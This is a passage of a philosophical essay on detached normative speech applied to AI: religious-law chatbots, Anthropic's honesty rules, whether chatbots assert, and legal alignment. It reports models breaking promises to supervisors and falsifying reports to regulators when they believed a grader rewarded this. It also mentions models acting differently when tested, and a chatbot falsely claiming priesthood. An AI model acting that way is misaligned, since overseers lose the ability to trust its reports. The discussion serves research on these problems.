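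Raz didn't think that his vegetarian friend had any reason to avoid the meat. By Williams's test, the friend could easily have a reason, because he cares about not eating meat, and a meat-eater could tell him so without adopting anyone else's point of view. If Williams was right, people who advise insiders need detached statements less often than Raz supposed, though the guide would still need one to say that the photograph is sacrilege.

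A village boy who cares nothing for the shrine is a harder case. His neighbours think he has as much reason as anyone to leave it alone, whatever he feels about it. On Queloz's reading, Williams can accept that this is how the matter looks to someone deliberating within the villagers' outlook. Someone who takes up the ethnographic stance will add that the reason exists only because people have certain dispositions, which the boy may lack. So if the guide tells him, "You have a reason not to photograph it," she may be right from the villagers' point of view but wrong if she is speaking for herself.

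Queloz discusses a suggestion of Williams's, which Miranda Fricker developed, that telling someone he has a reason can make it true. If the boy wants his neighbours' respect, hearing them speak as though he had a reason may lead him to care about the shrine, and then he will have one. The guide probably can't have this effect by saying the same words, because the boy knows that she won't think any less of him for taking the picture.

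## Chatbots that answer within religions and other practices (2023 to 2026)

Rebbe.io is an experimental chatbot that draws on digitised Jewish texts. In J. Weekly, a Californian Jewish newspaper, Danielle Sobkin recalls a woman asking a WhatsApp group whether she could still walk through her hallway on the Sabbath, because the lights had just switched to motion sensors. Observant Jews don't turn on lights on the Sabbath, and walking past a sensor might count as turning one on. The group offered jokes and half-answers until someone posted a screenshot of Rebbe.io's full answer, with sources.

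Sobkin asked Rebbe.io a similar question and got a 327-word answer in nine seconds. It listed four ways around the problem, including that she would be setting off the sensor only indirectly and that she wouldn't be doing it on purpose. The last was to consult her local Orthodox rabbi. When Sobkin called the friend who had first asked, the friend said she hadn't consulted one and that the AI answer "was good enough."

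Rebbe.io runs on a *language model*, an AI system that developers train to continue text and usually train further to answer questions as an assistant. The chatbot isn't Jewish, but its answer told people what Jewish law allowed them to do in much the same words a rabbi would use. The answer resembles the detached "You mustn't open it" of Raz's Catholic expert, except that the expert had a religion of her own and was talking to a friend who knew what it was.

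### Explaining a tarot card

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, has in effect written a rule for detached speech. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. They want Claude to be more honest than most people are, and not to tell even white lies. But they say that Claude deceives nobody if it answers accurately "within a framework whose presumption is clear from context". If a user asks what a tarot card means, for example, Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. (They expect to revise the document, but Anthropic's online *Claude’s Constitution* still had the same preface in late November 2026.)

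The word "accurately" means that Claude has the same responsibility as Raz's expert. Tarot readers usually take the Death card to mean that something is ending, not that someone will die. If Claude told a user that the card predicted a death, it would be describing tarot incorrectly, whether or not tarot can predict anything.

A "framework" can be broader than Raz's point of view. Raz was explaining normative statements, and "This card means an ending" doesn't tell anybody to do anything. It is more like a scientist's statement made on the assumption that some theory is valid, which Raz used as a comparison. A tarot reader who adds "so you shouldn't sign the lease" is making the kind of statement Raz was explaining.

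The requirement that the presumption be "clear from context" matches Raz's example, in which the expert and her friend both know that she is speaking from the Orthodox point of view. Askell and colleagues think it is equally clear that Claude isn't vouching for tarot. That is true for a user who is idly curious about a card, but less certain for a believer who asks what the Death card means for his operation next week. The context makes clear that his question is about tarot, but he may still take a fluent answer as a sign that there is some truth in tarot.

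Askell and colleagues' safeguard is that the user can always ask Claude directly whether it thinks tarot can predict the future. Raz didn't mention a similar safeguard, but his example allows for one, because the Orthodox friend could have asked the expert whether she herself thought God objected to umbrellas.

Anthropic also wants Claude to be careful with subjects like alternative medicine, mainly because the answers could cause harm, not because they would be dishonest. This fits Raz's account, which explains what detached statements mean but not when people should refrain from making them. "You should take this remedy and not the antibiotics" could be a correct and honest statement from a homeopath's point of view and still lead to someone's death.

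In a separate passage, Askell and colleagues distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones. Claude makes a sincere assertion when it speaks for itself and claims that something is true. An assertion is performative if Claude and the user both know that it doesn't directly express Claude's own views, as when the user asks for a persuasive essay or role-play. The standards of honesty apply only to sincere assertions.

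By that definition, the Catholic expert's "You mustn't open it" is performative. But it would be odd to treat it like a persuasive essay, because the expert's friend can complain if she gets Rabbinical law wrong, whereas someone who asks for the best case that the Earth is flat can't complain that the essay is false. Askell and colleagues don't say which kind of assertion an answer about tarot is. Since they require it to be accurate, they must regard it as at least partly sincere. If it were purely performative, Claude could give users the wrong meaning for the Death card without breaking any rule about honesty.

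### A priest married to a man

Rabbis had discussed Sabbath sensors before Rebbe.io existed, so its answer may have repeated an existing opinion. Raz's expert could also answer questions that nobody had considered. In 2023 Michael Broyde, a law professor and former director of an American rabbinical court, asked ChatGPT such a question.

Broyde (2025), in *AI and Jewish Law*, asked whether a *kohen*, a member of Judaism's hereditary priesthood, may give the priestly blessing if he is married to a man. Broyde had written an article concluding that he may, and had found almost no earlier discussion. He had ChatGPT 4.0 translate the rabbinic sources from his article, piece by piece. None of the sources discussed same-sex marriage. He then asked ChatGPT whether Jewish law allows such a man to give the blessing.

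ChatGPT's first answer began with the general rule in the sources that priests who have sinned may still give the blessing, because its effect depends on God's mercy and not on their merits. Exceptions include a priest who publicly breaks the Sabbath or marries a woman forbidden to priests. Traditional law treats sex between men as a serious sin, but not as one that changes a man's status as those offences do. So the priest may "technically" still give the blessing.

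Broyde then had ChatGPT try again, and asked for a more complex analysis, a 2,500-word essay, and the strongest case for the opposite view. He thought the second answer was the best. It added that sins specific to priests are the most likely to disqualify them, whereas the ban on sex between men applies to every Jewish man. The long essay was weaker, and concluded that many authorities would probably bar the priest, although Broyde hadn't given ChatGPT any new sources. ChatGPT argued for the opposite view by appealing to *marit ayin*, a concern about permitted acts that look like forbidden ones. Broyde hadn't supplied that idea, and he noticed that ChatGPT used it loosely, as Jews sometimes do in conversation, rather than in the Talmud's narrower sense.

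For comparison, Broyde's colleague Paul Wolpe asked the question from a separate account without supplying sources. Broyde called the answer "almost worthless as a matter of Jewish law". RavGPT, a supposedly specialised chatbot, answered that the priest may not give the blessing. Broyde found this answer well written but "plainly wrong".

Broyde tested only one question, on which he had already reached a conclusion, and marked the answers himself. His friend Steven Weiner also pointed out that Broyde had done much of the work by choosing the relevant sources, which left ChatGPT with something more like a reading comprehension exercise. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the test is now better evidence of what kind of answer a chatbot gives than of how good the answer is.

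ChatGPT's answer was in some respects a detached statement of the kind Raz described. It applied Jewish law to a new question, as Raz's Catholic expert might have done. ChatGPT couldn't have found the conclusion in Broyde's sources, because none of them dealt with the case, though one reviewer suggested that a few web pages might have supplied some of the ideas. The answer also contained plain reports, for example that many Orthodox rabbis might forbid the blessing while more liberal ones might allow it.

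ChatGPT's first answer also included a disclaimer that, as an AI, it doesn't express personal opinions. The Catholic expert wouldn't need to say that. Her friend came for her opinion about what Jewish law requires, and she can give it without giving her opinion about whether anyone ought to obey that law.

### Explaining the law and issuing a ruling

ChatGPT's second answer carried a warning that it was "not a halachic ruling". Jewish law distinguishes a ruling from a statement of what the law says. In a ruling, or *pesak*, a qualified authority decides what the law requires of the person who asked. Rabbi Gil Student, in an essay excerpted in Mosaic's *Can Artificial Intelligence Render Decisions of Jewish Law?* (2023), argued that anyone who has studied Jewish law can tell people what a code says about a case, and that an AI might do it better. But he thought that issuing a new ruling is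 a religious act that only people who belong to the covenant and fulfil the commandments can perform. In a longer extract on the blog Judaism Reclaimed, he adds that this requirement would prevent someone from asking a gentile for a ruling.

On Student's view, then, the Catholic expert may tell her friend what the authorities say about umbrellas, but she can't rule on a gadget that came onto the market last week. Raz thought she could answer a question about one, and she can still work out what the law seems to require and say so. She may be right, but her answer is no more binding than a law student's conclusion about a case still before the courts.

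Student's distinction differs from Raz's, because a devout rabbi who reads out a passage from a code may endorse every word without ruling on anything.

Other Orthodox writers are stricter about who can answer. *AI Paskening Halacha* argues that when an item's status is in doubt, people need a living rabbi to permit it, because the Torah tells them to take their questions to the judges of their own day. Broyde doubts that the machine's lack of religion is the main obstacle. Some matzah, the unleavened bread for Passover, has to be made with a religious intention, and rabbis who accept machine-made matzah attribute that intention to the operator. Broyde thinks these rabbis could treat an accurate AI the same way.

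Broyde sees more difficulty in a requirement he takes from Rabbi David Cohen, that whoever issues a ruling must take religious responsibility for it and give the answer that is right for the person asking. In a time of need, an authority may rely on a minority opinion he would otherwise pass over. So a rabbi might want to know whether the hallway was the woman's only way out, and might give a different answer to a neighbour who has a back door. Broyde concludes that whether AI will ever issue rulings depends on what a ruling is. If issuing a ruling only means applying fixed rules to established facts, he expects AI will eventually be able to do it.

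### Answers from the wrong point of view

Even someone who only wants to know what the law says may have to specify which community's law. Some Hasidic Jews won't eat matzah that has touched liquid during Passover, while many other Jews will. Broyde reports that ChatGPT's answer about this changes, as it should, depending on whether the user claims to belong to a Hasidic or a Middle Eastern community. The Orthodox Jew in Raz's example didn't have to say which community he belonged to, because he was asking a friend.

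In *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, Holm put three questions about Islamic law and tradition to ChatGPT, the Chinese model DeepSeek, the French chatbot Le Chat, and Usul.ai, which searches libraries of Islamic texts before it answers. She used a new account for each system, asked no follow-up questions, and scored each answer from 0 to 3 for accuracy, sources, nuance and cultural sensitivity. Usul.ai scored 8 out of 9, DeepSeek 6, ChatGPT 4 and Le Chat 2. With only twelve answers marked by one person, the test is weak evidence of which system is best, but some of the answers show what can go wrong.

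One of Holm's questions was whether Islamic law permits non-Muslims in a Muslim-majority country to drink alcohol. ChatGPT answered that it does, under certain conditions, and DeepSeek answered that it doesn't, though both cited the same medieval legal work. Usul.ai answered that non-Muslims generally may not drink, but can do so in private. Le Chat answered that it depends on national law. That may be useful to a tourist, but it doesn't answer the question, and a reader who didn't notice this would mistake a claim about national law for one about Islamic law.

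Holm also asked whether a ruling from the Hanafi school, one of several schools of Islamic law, automatically applies to Muslims everywhere. All four systems correctly answered that it doesn't. So the question "What does Islamic law say about this?" may have no single answer unless the user names a school. A chatbot that gives a single answer without naming a school has chosen a point of view for the user.

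Her last question was about a saying popularly attributed to the Prophet Muhammad, "Seek knowledge even unto China." DeepSeek answered that there was no reliable evidence for it, but added "peace be upon him" after the Prophet's name. Holm thinks it may have picked up the phrase from religious sources. A believer and an atheist could answer this historical question identically, but the phrase made DeepSeek's answer sound like a devout Muslim's.

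### Father Justin

Catholic Answers, an American group that explains and defends Catholicism, deliberately made its chatbot sound like a believer. In April 2024 it launched "Father Justin", an AI priest that answered spoken questions about the faith. America Magazine (2024) reports that the chatbot called users "my child" and that an English professor got it to claim that a living bishop had ordained it. According to Al-Sibai's *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers*, it told the magazine Futurism that it lived in Assisi and had felt called to the priesthood from a young age. Deseret News (2024) reports that when a woman addressed it as Catholics do at the start of confession, it absolved her of her sins.

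Catholic Answers quickly removed its chatbot's priestly title and renamed it "Justin". The group's president, Christopher Check, said people had been concerned about presenting a chatbot as a priest.

Father Justin spoke as a committed insider. When he assured users that he was "as real as the faith we share", he purported to endorse the Church's rules, as a real priest does. Absolution raises a different problem, because "I absolve you" doesn't state a norm, committed or detached. Catholics believe that a priest who says it does something for the sinner that nobody else can do, much as Student thinks that nobody outside the covenant can issue a ruling. Catholic Answers dealt with that problem by demoting Justin to a layman, but a layman can share the faith as fully as a priest, so the demotion didn't make his statements detached.

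The demotion probably didn't make the chatbot's answers about doctrine less reliable either, because Catholic Answers had drawn them from Church teaching all along. Someone asking whether to fast could have relied on them equally before and after.

Anthropic's rules would have forbidden part of Justin's performance. Askell and colleagues let businesses give Claude a persona with its own name and personality, but Claude must not claim to be human when a user sincerely asks. They don't discuss whether a persona may profess a religion. An animated priest's "we believe" may be performative, since everybody who talks to him may know it is part of the act. But a user who is losing her faith and asks Justin whether he really believes in God may not want an answer in character.

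A chatbot for Catholics doesn't have to play a Catholic character. Magisterium AI, the subject of The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025), draws on 27,000 documents connected to the Church. Such a system can answer "The Church requires you to fast today" and cite the document without anyone pretending that it shares the faith.

### An adviser without a religion

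The friend of Raz's expert doesn't mistake "You mustn't open it" for her own opinion, because he knows she is a Catholic. People who ask Rebbe.io about the Sabbath presumably don't make that mistake either, because they don't think a chatbot has any religion.

This works for umbrellas and hallway lights, because hardly anyone outside Judaism has views about using them on a Saturday. It works less well for norms that a chatbot's makers might want it to promote. Suppose a Muslim asks a general-purpose chatbot whether he may charge his brother interest on a loan, and it answers, "No, you shouldn't." He may take this for Islamic law when it is only conventional advice about lending money to relatives. The wife's remark that her husband's breakfast was gluttonous was similarly ambiguous, but he could ask her what she meant and draw on years of knowing her.

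A detached speaker needn't share the point of view she speaks from. A chatbot with no views would meet that condition, but so would a parrot that had learned to say "You mustn't open it." The expert's detachment is interesting because she could have spoken for herself and her friend understands that she hasn't.

Her views are also useful to him, because he can ask what she thinks of the umbrella rule if he is having doubts about it. Askell and colleagues similarly say that users can ask what Claude thinks about tarot, which assumes that Claude has some view to give. A user who got the disclaimer that ChatGPT gave Broyde would have less reason to ask what the chatbot thinks.

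### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

A language model that applies a norm well may or may not be able to accept it. Some philosophers doubt that models can state anything at all. If models can, answers like Rebbe.io's should be among the easier cases, because a detached speaker doesn't have to accept the norm she states.

Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that our concept of assertion is "tied to the notion of deciding to say something", which may or may not match what one believes. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes him to explain why some people will reject outright the idea that chatbots can assert things, although many philosophers who have written on the subject accept it. If a model neither believes nor decides anything, it can't assert that the woman may use her hallway. The paper suggests that this may matter less than it seems, because people might still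 gain knowledge from what we could call the model's "quasi-assertion", much as they do from one another, provided that the output depends reliably on information the model has. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know what is in the codes.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a program called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. Its programmers trained it by repeatedly adjusting it to bring its scores closer to those of human assessors. Cappelen and Dever consider whether the function of such outputs helps explain how the program can say something about Lucie, and they try to do this without settling whether it has a mind.

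In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn agree that function matters, but they argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can also sanction it. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first condition. Further training for accuracy might allow it to meet that condition, but the second looks harder. If the Catholic expert misled her friend, he could reproach her, and she would be embarrassed. Rebbe.io's users can complain or leave, and its developers can retrain the model. Retraining may well stop the model from repeating the mistake, as a sanction might, but fixing a calculator also stops it from repeating a mistake. A reproach works on the expert because she understands what she did wrong.

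In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Bayne (2024) find weighty arguments on both sides of the question of whether chatbots make assertions. They propose a middle category, *proto-assertion*, based on how children come to make assertions. A toddler who announces that the dog has gone out is telling her father something, even if he wouldn't hold her to it as he would an adult. Chatbots might be doing something similar, but the comparison is imperfect. Parents start scolding children for lying long before the children could follow an argument about rabbinic sources, whereas a chatbot can produce such an argument but scolding it serves no purpose.

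Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that better models won't change this. On this view, only people decide whether a model's output is correct, whether to rely on it, and who is responsible for the consequences. Committing oneself to a claim means having a place among people who challenge one another and face the consequences of being wrong, and no test of a system's abilities could show that it has such a place. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

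If Fenoglio is right, Rebbe.io's "you may" isn't a detached statement, because the chatbot can't make even the commitment the Catholic expert makes, which is to having got Rabbinical law right. The developers had probably never thought about this woman's hallway, so it is hard to treat the statement as theirs in the way that a reference book's statements are its publisher's responsibility. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that treating a chatbot as someone else's proxy doesn't settle who is responsible for what it says. Löhr thinks we must either accept that chatbots don't really speak or broaden our idea of responsibility to include them.

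Whoever posted the screenshot in the WhatsApp group was in effect telling the woman that Jewish law allowed her to use her hallway on the Sabbath, and she could at least hold that person responsible if this was wrong. The statement could have been a detached one, since the person who posted it didn't have to keep the Sabbath.

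## Applying rules and accepting them in AI systems (2025 to 2026)

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a start-up whose founder hands its market research to an AI agent. An agent of this kind is a program built on a language model that can act on its own, for example by visiting websites and copying what it finds. Suppose one website's terms of service forbid automated copying. The agent might be able to explain exactly why copying the site's prices would break the terms, and then copy the prices anyway.

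The agent may be able to apply a rule without accepting it in Hart's sense, as a standard for its own conduct and everyone else's. Raz's Catholic expert can do this with Rabbinical law, and people who ask a chatbot about that law need it only to do the same. The owner of the website also needs the agent to follow the rule.

### New shoes and dirty feet

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tested whether models judge breaches of simple rules as people do. One rule banned shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean. A visitor in dirty boots violates both the rule's wording and its purpose. Someone in brand-new shoes violates only its wording, while someone with filthy bare feet violates only its purpose. The other rules banned dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, and shooting wild animals.

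Earlier studies had found that models answer such questions much as people do. But the stories in those studies were already online, so the models might have learned the published answers in training. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a matching set of new stories, which appeared online only after the models' training data ended. In one old story, a customer brings a naughty monkey into a restaurant that bans dogs; in the new version, the customer brings a squawking parrot.

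The researchers gave one of the two sets of stories to 115 newly recruited people and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They asked how strongly each agreed that the person in the story had broken the rule. Both people and models took account of the letter of a rule and its purpose. The researchers had expected the same pattern from both sets, but people gave slightly less weight to the letter in the new stories, and so did all four models. The models can hardly have memorised that difference, since the researchers hadn't known about it.

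Four more experiments brought the number of models tested to 13. In one, the researchers reworded the instructions and reversed the scale, so that 7 meant strong disagreement. The models' average answers still matched people's closely, with a median correlation of about 0.91. In another, they varied how much five newer models reasoned before answering, which made no detectable difference for most of them.

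The remaining two experiments drew on the finding that people rely more on the letter of a rule when they have to wait 15 seconds before answering than when they have to answer within four. Nunes and colleagues told eight models either that they had four seconds or that they must reflect for 15, though neither instruction changed how long a model took. The instructions did not affect the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Two other models shifted just as people do, and the rest shifted only partly or in the opposite direction.

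Nunes and colleagues think that a model shows more competence by ignoring time pressure. This seems right if the question is whether the visitor broke the rule, because the answer doesn't depend on how long anyone has to think about it. The friend on the doorstep was dealing with that kind of question when he told his guest what the rule required. A model that works out what hurried people would say is doing something more like the work of the sociologist who studied the shoe rule.

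### When nobody states the purpose

These results suggest that models can use a rule's purpose to judge a new case, as the friend did when his guest asked about slippers. But the friend had to know or guess why the family cared about shoes, whereas the stories gave the models the purpose. They were told that the restaurant had banned dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers, and then asked whether someone with a noisy parrot had broken the rule.

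The guide at the village shrine had a harder job because she had to work out for herself what the villagers cared about. She also had to judge what they would find humble or presumptuous, which is harder than judging whether a parrot is noisy. McDowell's example was kindness, which is not much like a ban on dogs, so a model's success with the ban is little evidence of whether he was right about outsiders.

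A more direct test would use a thick concept from a community the model knew little about. Researchers could give the model some of the community's past verdicts without explaining them, then ask about new cases on which the community's members agree. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, cite a related 2025 finding by Kilov and colleagues. Raters judged models' moral reasoning to be at least as good as people's when the morally important features of a case were clear, but worse when they weren't. Models have improved since then, so the finding is better evidence about which part of the task is hard than about what current models can do.

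Even a perfect score on such a test might not show that a model grasps the point of a concept, as Williams thought an observer must. A language model is the closest thing anyone has built to the observer who has a record of a million verdicts and might predict the next one without knowing why anyone cared. But a walker who only wants to know whether to put his camera away could rely on either that observer or one who grasps the point.

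The models' answers also varied less than people's, even though Nunes and colleagues adjusted each model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, to match the human spread of answers as closely as possible. In the first experiment, the answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus varied only about half as much as people's, and on some stories a model gave the same answer every time. This isn't very surprising, since asking one model 240 times is in some ways like asking one person 240 times, but it matters if people use a model to find out what a community thinks. If the villagers were split over the photograph, a model that gave the majority's answer every time would hide the split.

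### First filing or second

Lawyers mostly need help with hard cases. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that language models aren't yet fit to help judges interpret contracts and statutes. One of their examples is a real dispute over a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of the marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted.

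Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who support using models in this way, had put the question to an OpenAI model and looked at the probabilities it gave to possible next words. "Second" was more than 100 times as likely as "first". When Grimmelmann and colleagues tried a later version of the same model, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". Small changes in wording also affected the result, with a related model favoring "first" in the phrase "the … filing" and "second" in "the date of the … filing". When they made the question multiple choice, GPT-3.5 almost always answered A, whichever filing that was.

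Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may not make such crude mistakes. The newer models that Nunes and colleagues tested gave much steadier answers. But the two sets of results don't really conflict. Nunes and colleagues averaged many answers about rules whose purpose was plain, and even there the wording of the instructions had some effect. The divorcing couple needed one answer to a question their contract left ambiguous, so a method that is right on average can still be of little comfort to them.

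Grimmelman and colleagues also question whether the answers measure the right thing, a problem that steadier answers wouldn't solve. They compare this to surveying breakfast cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun. However many people answered, and however consistently, the survey would only show what they believed. Likewise, the match that Nunes and colleagues found is with what ordinary people think breaks a rule. For a household's shoe rule, there may be little more to know. But the English court that counted a poultry shed as a vehicle was applying regulations, and most ordinary people surveyed would probably have said it wasn't one.

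Grimmelmann and colleagues worry that a persuasive judicial opinion is no longer much evidence that anyone reasoned carefully. People trust a judge's written opinion partly because producing one used to require legal reasoning, but a model can produce an opinion that reads just as well through a different process. They don't claim that only a being with moral faculties can judge.

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, advise judges not to ask a chatbot what a legal term means, partly because slight changes in the question can reverse the answer. But they think a judge could use one to look for arguments she has overlooked. This avoids much of this problem because she can check an argument herself more easily than a bare answer about what a word means.

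### An agent that accepts the law

Even if the start-up's agent can apply the website's terms correctly, it must still be made to follow them. Kolt considers threatening AI agents with sanctions, such as confiscating their assets, barring them from certain activities or shutting them down. This would treat them like Holmes's bad man. But Kolt also points out that developers may not want to build agents that can lose them money, that people may be unable to shut down an agent more capable than they are, and that nobody knows whether such threats would deter an agent.

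Kolt therefore draws on Hart to suggest that it would be highly desirable to design agents that take the internal point of view towards the law. Such an agent would obey the law even when nobody could punish it. Kolt thinks it might also respect the spirit of the law, not just its letter. The security researcher Bruce Schneier has imagined giving an AI system all the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. He expects it would find loopholes, some too complicated for people ever to notice.

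Kolt is right that an agent that accepted the law would obey it without being threatened. It is less clear that such an agent would respect the law's spirit. A judge can fully accept a legal system and still read its statutes as literally as she can, because she thinks judges should. The models that Nunes and colleagues tested could tell when someone had defeated the purpose of a rule, whether or not they accepted any rules themselves. An agent that closed loopholes instead of using them would need to care about what a law was for, which is more than Hart meant by acceptance.

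Kolt's proposal belongs to a wider programme called legal alignment, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) defines as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. For example, an agent designed this way wouldn't make fraudulent claims when advertising a product, even if the law of fraud applied only to people. Its designers would have to decide which country's laws it should follow and whether it should read them literally or in light of their purpose. They could also borrow methods of legal interpretation to help it handle situations its instructions don't cover. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", to be used alongside other ways of making AI safe.

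An agent can operate in accordance with the law without accepting it, as most drivers do who are afraid of fines. To accept the rule against automated copying, the start-up's agent would have to behave in several further ways:

- It would leave the prices alone even if the website couldn't detect the copying and nobody would ever find out.
- It would object if another agent offered it prices copied from the site, and would give the rule as its reason.
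- It would treat a complaint as fair if it had copied the prices itself, and would try to put things right, perhaps by deleting them.
- It would not criticise other agents for keeping to the rule, even if their doing so cost the company a sale.

Treating criticism as fair is the easiest of these to fake. Chatbots are prone to flattery, and one that apologises whenever a user complains isn't holding itself to any standard. A driver who accepts the rule about red lights will admit to running one, but will argue if the light was green. A tester would therefore need to accuse the agent both of things it had done and of things it hadn't, and see whether it could tell the difference.

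Under Hart's theory, only officials must accept the law, so the start-up's agent needs no particular attitude toward it if it is only shopping for data. But Kolt expects AI agents to draft laws, decide cases and choose whom to prosecute as well. An AI judge would hold a position that Hart thought required accepting the law.

Kolt calls it "a tall order" to build agents that see themselves as bound by duty, and points out that models tend to find shortcuts that pass a test without achieving its purpose. Models can also often detect when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently. A developer who trained an agent to do everything on the list might therefore get one that did so only while it expected to be scored.

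### A promise to the supervisor

Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that gets high scores for honesty may become honest, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards honesty, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these has happened.

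*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of a version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents didn't describe how any AI had behaved, so that the models couldn't simply copy an example.

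The researchers then gave each copy a programming task. Each copy had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and it could complete the task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in the training run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

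The late version kept its promise more reliably than the early one when the model believed the grader wanted honesty. Someone who tested only this case would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

In one case the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version's written reasoning described its planned action as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and it then carried out the action. It had applied the idea of a promise correctly, much as Raz thought the bad man could apply the idea of a duty.

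Wanting a reward doesn't by itself rule out acceptance. On Hart's view, a judge who works for her salary can accept the law if she applies it even when nobody is checking. If the late version had been like her, it would have kept its promises even when it believed the grader cared about something else. Instead, its promise-keeping largely depended on what it thought would score well.

Højmark and colleagues also gave the models conflicting beliefs about trivial matters, such as whether to write programs with single or double quotation marks. They set the grader's preference against those of users and OpenAI's leaders, and against an invented European law, the Digital Code Clarity Act. Over the training run, the models on average sided more and more with the grader against all three. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they weren't just becoming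 more responsive to authority in general.

The results for the invented law don't show that the models would ignore a real one. The researchers included it because they expected it to carry little weight in a programming task, and few people would feel bound by a statute on quotation marks either. These versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that developers normally give a model before releasing it. But the same method could test an agent's respect for a law that matters, by changing what the agent believes the grader wants and checking whether the agent still obeys the law.

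### The judge who drafts with a chatbot

In 2023 Lord Justice Birss, a judge of the English Court of Appeal, said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the answer into a judgment. He already knew what the paragraph should say, and called the chatbot "jolly useful". The paragraph's status is fairly clear, because a judge checked it and issued it as part of a judgment.

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks what would happen if no person stood behind the reasons in that way. Avery calls problems such as bias and inaccuracy "easy" because people can at least imagine solutions to them. The "hard" problem is whether law made by AI could be as legitimate as law made by people, even if the AI reasoned exactly as a good judge does. Avery doesn't claim to know the answer but gives reasons for doubt.

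A woman contests a fine in court, and an AI system considers what she says, applies the rules perfectly and issues a correct written decision. Avery, drawing on the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, suggests that she may still not have had what a hearing is meant to provide, a person who listens to her, explains how her arguments were handled and takes responsibility for the result. On this view, the system's output conforms to the norms of judging, but the system doesn't take part in the practice of people giving reasons to one another and answering for them. Fenoglio makes a similar argument about assertion.

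Another reason for doubt concerns consciousness. Avery reports that Joshua Davis, another legal scholar, argues that moral judgement requires a first-person point of view, from which someone can endorse reasons and live by them. Avery illustrates how a system might lack this with John Searle's story of a man in a sealed room who knows no Chinese. The man answers written questions in Chinese by following an English rulebook for matching symbols, and the people outside believe he understands Chinese. If models work this way, their success with new stories about parrots doesn't show that they understand rules, since a good enough rulebook would also cover those stories.

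Hart's account is some help against the argument from consciousness, because he identified acceptance by what people do and say rather than by what they feel. Someone who requires an AI judge to have inner experience requires more than Hart did of human judges, although he presumably assumed they had it.

The argument about the hearing is harder to answer. An AI system could be built to reconsider when the woman pointed out a mistake, and might do so more readily than a tired magistrate. But if it treated her badly, she could blame only the people who installed it. She might happily accept that for a small fine, in return for a quick and accurate decision, but she seems less likely to accept it from a court that could send her to prison.

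Avery also appeals to evidence that law loses some of its perceived authority when people learn that a machine wrote it. In one study, participants read about a court ruling on the use of a public park. The text of the ruling was always the same, but the court had either worked alone, used AI for research, or merely approved an opinion that AI had researched and drafted. Avery compares such cases to two identical apples, one of which gives people no sense that it is food. If nothing else could explain the difference, we might conclude that that one wasn't really an apple.

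But participants learned that a machine had written one of the rulings, and that knowledge could explain the difference instead. People might also lose their appetite for a good apple if someone told them it came from a laboratory. A positivist would add that a judgment is law if the rule of recognition makes it so, whatever the public thinks of its author. Avery replies that this addresses legal validity, not how law earns legitimacy in the eyes of the people it governs. The reply is fair, but it makes the hard problem partly a question about public trust, and people might come to trust AI judges as they got used to them.

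### Acting from a norm

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could in principle do more than conform. They begin with John Rawls, who held that people count as full members of a political society if they have a conception of their own good and a sense of justice. A sense of justice includes the ability to act *from* principles of justice, "and not merely in accordance with" them. This seems to require the inner commitment that Avery's sources say machines lack.

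Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls needed the distinction because he was worried about citizens who comply only while it suits them. A religious group, for instance, might support toleration while it is small and abandon it after winning a majority. On their reading, the problem is that the group's support is fragile, whatever its members feel. Someone acts from a principle if she would keep to it across the full range of circumstances, including those in which she would gain by breaking it, and meeting this condition does not require consciousness.

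They add that people can't prove their own motives either. Kant thought that nobody could be certain of ever having acted purely from duty. Testers can at least run an AI system through the same vote many times, placing it sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and see whether its behaviour changes. They may also be able to look inside it for signs of which reasons affect what it does.

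Højmark and colleagues ran something close to such a test on promise-keeping, and the late version of o3 failed. This result fits the view of Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who don't think current systems have a sense of justice and expect that developers would have to build one deliberately.

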